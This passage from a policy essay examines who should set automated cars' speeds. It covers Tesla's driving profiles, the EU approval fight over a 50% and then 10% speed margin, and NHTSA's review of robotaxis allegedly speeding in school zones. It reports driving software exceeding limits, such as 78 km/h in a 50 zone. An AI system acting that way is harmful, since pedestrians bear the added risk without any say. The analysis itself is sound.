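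This works like a toll on danger, so a rich owner could simply pay the $50 and put strangers second. It also works only if the insurer knows the setting and victims can prove it. For an event this rare, with at most a handful of cases to learn from, a single public rule would be easier to check than millions of private settings.

### Sloth, Standard and Mad Max

Many owners can already influence how their car treats other people by choosing how fast it drives. Driving faster shortens their trip but makes a crash worse for whoever they hit. Until October 2025, users of Tesla's supervised software could set how far above the speed limit the car might go. Version 14 replaced that setting with fixed profiles, which now run from Sloth, the most cautious, through Chill, Standard and Hurry to Mad Max.

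After drivers reported on social media that Teslas in Mad Max mode were speeding, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for information. It also told Reuters that the human driver is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle". Tesla responded by reposting a description of the mode as the one to choose "if you are running late".

IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that the profiles determine how fast the car goes and how often it overtakes and changes lanes, and that their behavior can change sharply from one software update to the next. A car may therefore start driving differently even though its owner hasn't changed the profile. Some owners complain that Standard is too fast, while others have found Mad Max driving below the speed limit.

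Tesla's Full Self-Driving can still warn the driver above a chosen speed, but it no longer treats that speed as a limit. Fred Lambert, who edits the car site Electrek, described the result in *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket*. He was showing the software to two friends in Quebec, with the profile set to Standard, when it reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Police stopped him less than two minutes after he had switched it on. Under the old system he would have allowed 15 km/h over the limit, and the car would have held about 65 km/h. Lambert accepts that he has to pay the ticket, but argues that a driver who is responsible for the speed should be able to set it. He now uses the software less on roads other than motorways.

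In August 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, ruled out bringing back the cap, a maximum speed set by the driver. He called it an "anti pattern", programmers' term for a common fix that does more harm than good. Tesla wants the software to learn its occupants' preferences instead. Tesla has a point, because the right speed depends on rain, parked cars and children on the pavement, and a fixed number can't adjust for them. That is a reason not to use the number as a target, but a cap still lets the software drive slower whenever it judges that it should. Owners told IT之家 that the wrong speed is a common reason for taking over from the software, so it still has more to learn about their preferences.

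A car that learns how fast to drive from its owner's preferences learns only from the person who gains from going fast, and pedestrians have no say in its speed.

### Sweden's zero and Germany's ten per cent

American regulators do not approve supervised systems before they go on sale. In Europe, an authority has to test each update first, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave Tesla's software its first European approval in April 2026. According to RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*, the approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands, but other EU countries could choose to recognise it. The European version left out the Mad Max mode but let drivers set the car to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. That allowed 150 km/h on a road limited to 100, or 45 km/h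 in a 30 zone, as Vincent Lautier calculates in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*.

In a letter of 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration warned against letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" and recommended a vote against EU approval unless Tesla removed the feature that allows speeding. Reuters obtained the letter through a freedom of information request. Estonia also had concerns about speeding but allowed the system because the driver remains responsible, and Denmark's road authority said that keeping to the limit is the driver's job, according to TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026).

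Denmark's position determines who is at fault afterwards, while Sweden's concerns how fast the cars will go. Fining the driver does little to protect pedestrians if the software lets the driver speed just by leaving a setting unchanged.

The table shows what is at stake on a street with a 30 km/h limit. In its scenario, a pedestrian steps out at exactly the distance a car travelling at 30 km/h needs to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s².

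| Speed | Time to drive 1 km | What happens to the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 120 seconds | The car stops just short |
| 33 km/h (10% over) | 109 seconds | The car hits them at about 18 km/h |
| 45 km/h (50% over) | 80 seconds | The car hits them at about 43 km/h |

At 45 km/h, the car has barely begun to brake when it reaches the pedestrian. The driver saves 40 seconds a kilometre if the street is clear enough to keep that speed, while the pedestrian bears almost all of the extra danger. Cutting the excess to 10% removes most of the harm but not all of it, and the driver still saves 11 seconds a kilometre. Lautier also reports that in Belgium, which had already allowed the system, a pedestrian-safety group found the cars speeding on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches it tested. The group may have chosen streets where the cars were likely to speed, but even a much lower share would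 show that the feature was in use where it does the most damage.

France refused to authorise the software in July because of the 50% margin and because it thought drivers might not watch closely enough at junctions, on roundabouts and during lane changes. On 6 October, Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced a deal in which Tesla agreed to a 10% limit and offered to drop the name Full Self-Driving. He said Germany would push for EU approval. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that the ministry accepted 10% rather than zero because small excesses can sometimes smooth the flow of traffic.

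That reason has some force on a motorway. If everyone else is doing 140 in a 130 zone, a car at 130 in the middle lane makes others brake and pull out around it. Lambert makes a similar point about a robot doing exactly 50 while the traffic does 60. But the argument weakens as automated cars become common. On a street where nobody can overtake, one car at the limit holds everyone behind it to the limit, much as the steady car on the ring road ended the stop-and-go wave for the cars behind. Ten thousand such cars would slow a city's traffic without any new cameras. That benefit is lost when cars take their speed from other drivers, as they do under the European software's "contextual" setting. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, lists that setting among the ways the system departs from current rules.

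A flat percentage also treats very different roads alike. Ten per cent over the limit is 13 km/h on a French motorway and 3 km/h outside a school. The case for letting cars exceed the limit is strongest on motorways, where almost nobody is on foot. Allowing it there but banning it in 30 km/h zones would address Germany's reason for allowing an excess and much of Sweden's objection.

RDW approved the lower cap on 3 November. The excess now returns to zero each time the car starts, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), and other speed functions are off until the driver turns them on. After a second update, a driver who wants a higher maximum than the one displayed has to scroll the control wheel upwards to confirm it, and the speed-limit sign on the screen pulses red while the car is over the limit, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*.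 A driver who wants to speed must now choose to do so on every trip, with the number in view. The experiments on honesty suggest that this should reduce speeding, because people cheated less when they had to specify more exactly what the machine would do. It also makes the Danish answer fairer, since the driver who pays the fine has at least chosen the speed.

RDW announced the changes together with the system's new European name, Tesla Assisted Driving. It found no adverse effect on how the cars drove. According to TechCentral.ie, the Dutch authorities had reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents", which is hard to interpret without a definition of "relevant". Human drivers would have had about 56 injury crashes over that distance, by the benchmark Waymo uses for American city streets. Dutch roads are safer, and some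 of the distance was on motorways, but having no injury crashes would still be remarkable, and few safety researchers would accept that result without seeing how RDW counted.

### The vote on 15 December

The EU's Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, where each member state has a representative, is due to discuss Tesla's assisted driving system on 15 December, and the draft agenda allows for a vote. Approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. On 4 December, France's transport minister said France would vote yes, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

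The result is still open. Eleven countries had recognised the approval by November, but they have only a little over 15% of the EU's population, according to Clubic's *Tesla obtient un feu vert temporaire en Finlande*. If all eleven voted yes and Germany, France and Italy joined them, the yes side would have 14 countries with about 62% of the population, still one country and a few percentage points short. Spain or Poland could close the gap. Recognising the approval at home does not commit a country to a yes vote, as Finland has pointed out. Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* on 2 December that the European Commission had confirmed Tesla must make further safety changes before EU approval.

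A rejection would cancel the national approvals already granted, including the Dutch one, which would lapse after six months. That makes it harder for a small country to vote for Sweden's position, because it would be voting to switch off cars its residents already use. Countries that wanted a lower limit had more leverage before the first approval than they have now.

According to *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, a letter from the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, approving Tesla's system would oblige the Commission to start changing the general rules for assisted driving systems. Any excess the committee accepts for Tesla could therefore become the starting point for every other manufacturer.

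### Speeding past schools with nobody at the wheel

The American and Danish answers both depend on a human driver, which a driverless car does not have. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. The agency opened an evaluation on 9 October, according to its *ODI Resume* (2026). The file covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes or injuries.

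Three clips can't show how often this happens, and the agency hasn't decided whether to grant the petition, which would lead to a full investigation. But responsibility is clearer here than in any case involving a supervised car, because no driver chose the Hurry setting or failed to watch the road. If the robotaxis speed past schools, the cause is Tesla's software, either because it misreads the zone or because the company accepts some speeding as normal. Those causes call for different remedies, and a regulator could distinguish them by checking whether the software had identified the correct limit at the time.

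School zones also raise the question of how far software should copy human habits. A car that learns from ordinary drivers learns that people often drive slightly over the limit. Near a school, that habit is dangerous enough that many countries put up separate signs.

### Owner, manufacturer or state

The three possible setters have different reasons to be careless, and different people can call them to account.

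| Who sets it | Who gains from a loose setting | Who can hold the setter to account |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The owner, who arrives sooner | Police, courts and insurers, one driver at a time |
| Manufacturer | The company, through sales, and its customers | Safety regulators, and juries after a crash |
| State | Drivers, who vote, and industries the government wants to attract | Voters, parliaments and courts, slowly |

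Under all three, most of the added danger falls on people outside the car.

Owners know things nobody else does, such as that a passenger is in labour or that the road ahead floods. They also have the most direct reason to save a few seconds by putting a stranger at risk, and police catch only a small fraction of those who do. Letting owners make their cars more cautious than the rules require does little harm to other people, but their freedom to make them less cautious needs a limit.

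A manufacturer has the data to set speeds well, and regulators can have its software corrected in every car at once. NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations by Teslas, for example, covers 2.9 million cars, and the reports behind it include 14 crashes and 23 injuries. But a manufacturer's customers are the people inside the car, who can complain when it is slow or switch off the self-driving system, as Lambert did when it was too fast. Pedestrians have no such relationship with the company. Tesla's current arrangement in the US is the hardest of the possible combinations to defend, because the company decides how fast each profile drives and the driver is held responsible for it.

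Of the three, only the state has to consider people on foot at all, but it has interests of its own. Tesla's first European factory is near Berlin. Bilger's deal followed a conversation with Elon Musk on 9 September that became public only through the ministry's answer to a parliamentary question, according to mobiFlip's *Teslas Fahrassistent* (2026). In the Netherlands, Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill, according to emails obtained by Reuters and reported in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). A regulator that charges a company for testing its product has some reason to keep the company happy, even if RDW resisted.

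Still, a freedom of information request produced the Swedish letter, and a member of parliament could make a ministry disclose a phone call. There is no comparable way to find out why Standard set a speed of 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Lobbyists can push a state into a bad rule, but the rule is public, and the next government can change it.

This suggests dividing decisions about speed among the state, the owner and the manufacturer. The state would set a maximum for each kind of road, and the owner could choose anything below it. The manufacturer would have to keep each setting's meaning the same across updates or ask the owner again. Europe's November changes come close to this, except that their maximum is still 10% above the legal limit. The same division suits the passing distance between cyclist and lorry, where a public minimum would stop companies from competing for customers by putting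 cyclists at greater risk. It also suits the tunnel, where an owner's choice would matter so rarely that nobody could learn from the results.

How well a public ceiling works depends on the procedure that sets it. The EU committee meets in private, and in October it gave the Tesla file 25 minutes. ETSC complained that it had no formal opportunity to ask questions or give its view. Manufacturers can reach ministers by phone, and owners will hear from the manufacturer. Publishing the test results and taking written comments before the vote would give pedestrians who cross 30 km/h streets a way to be heard too.
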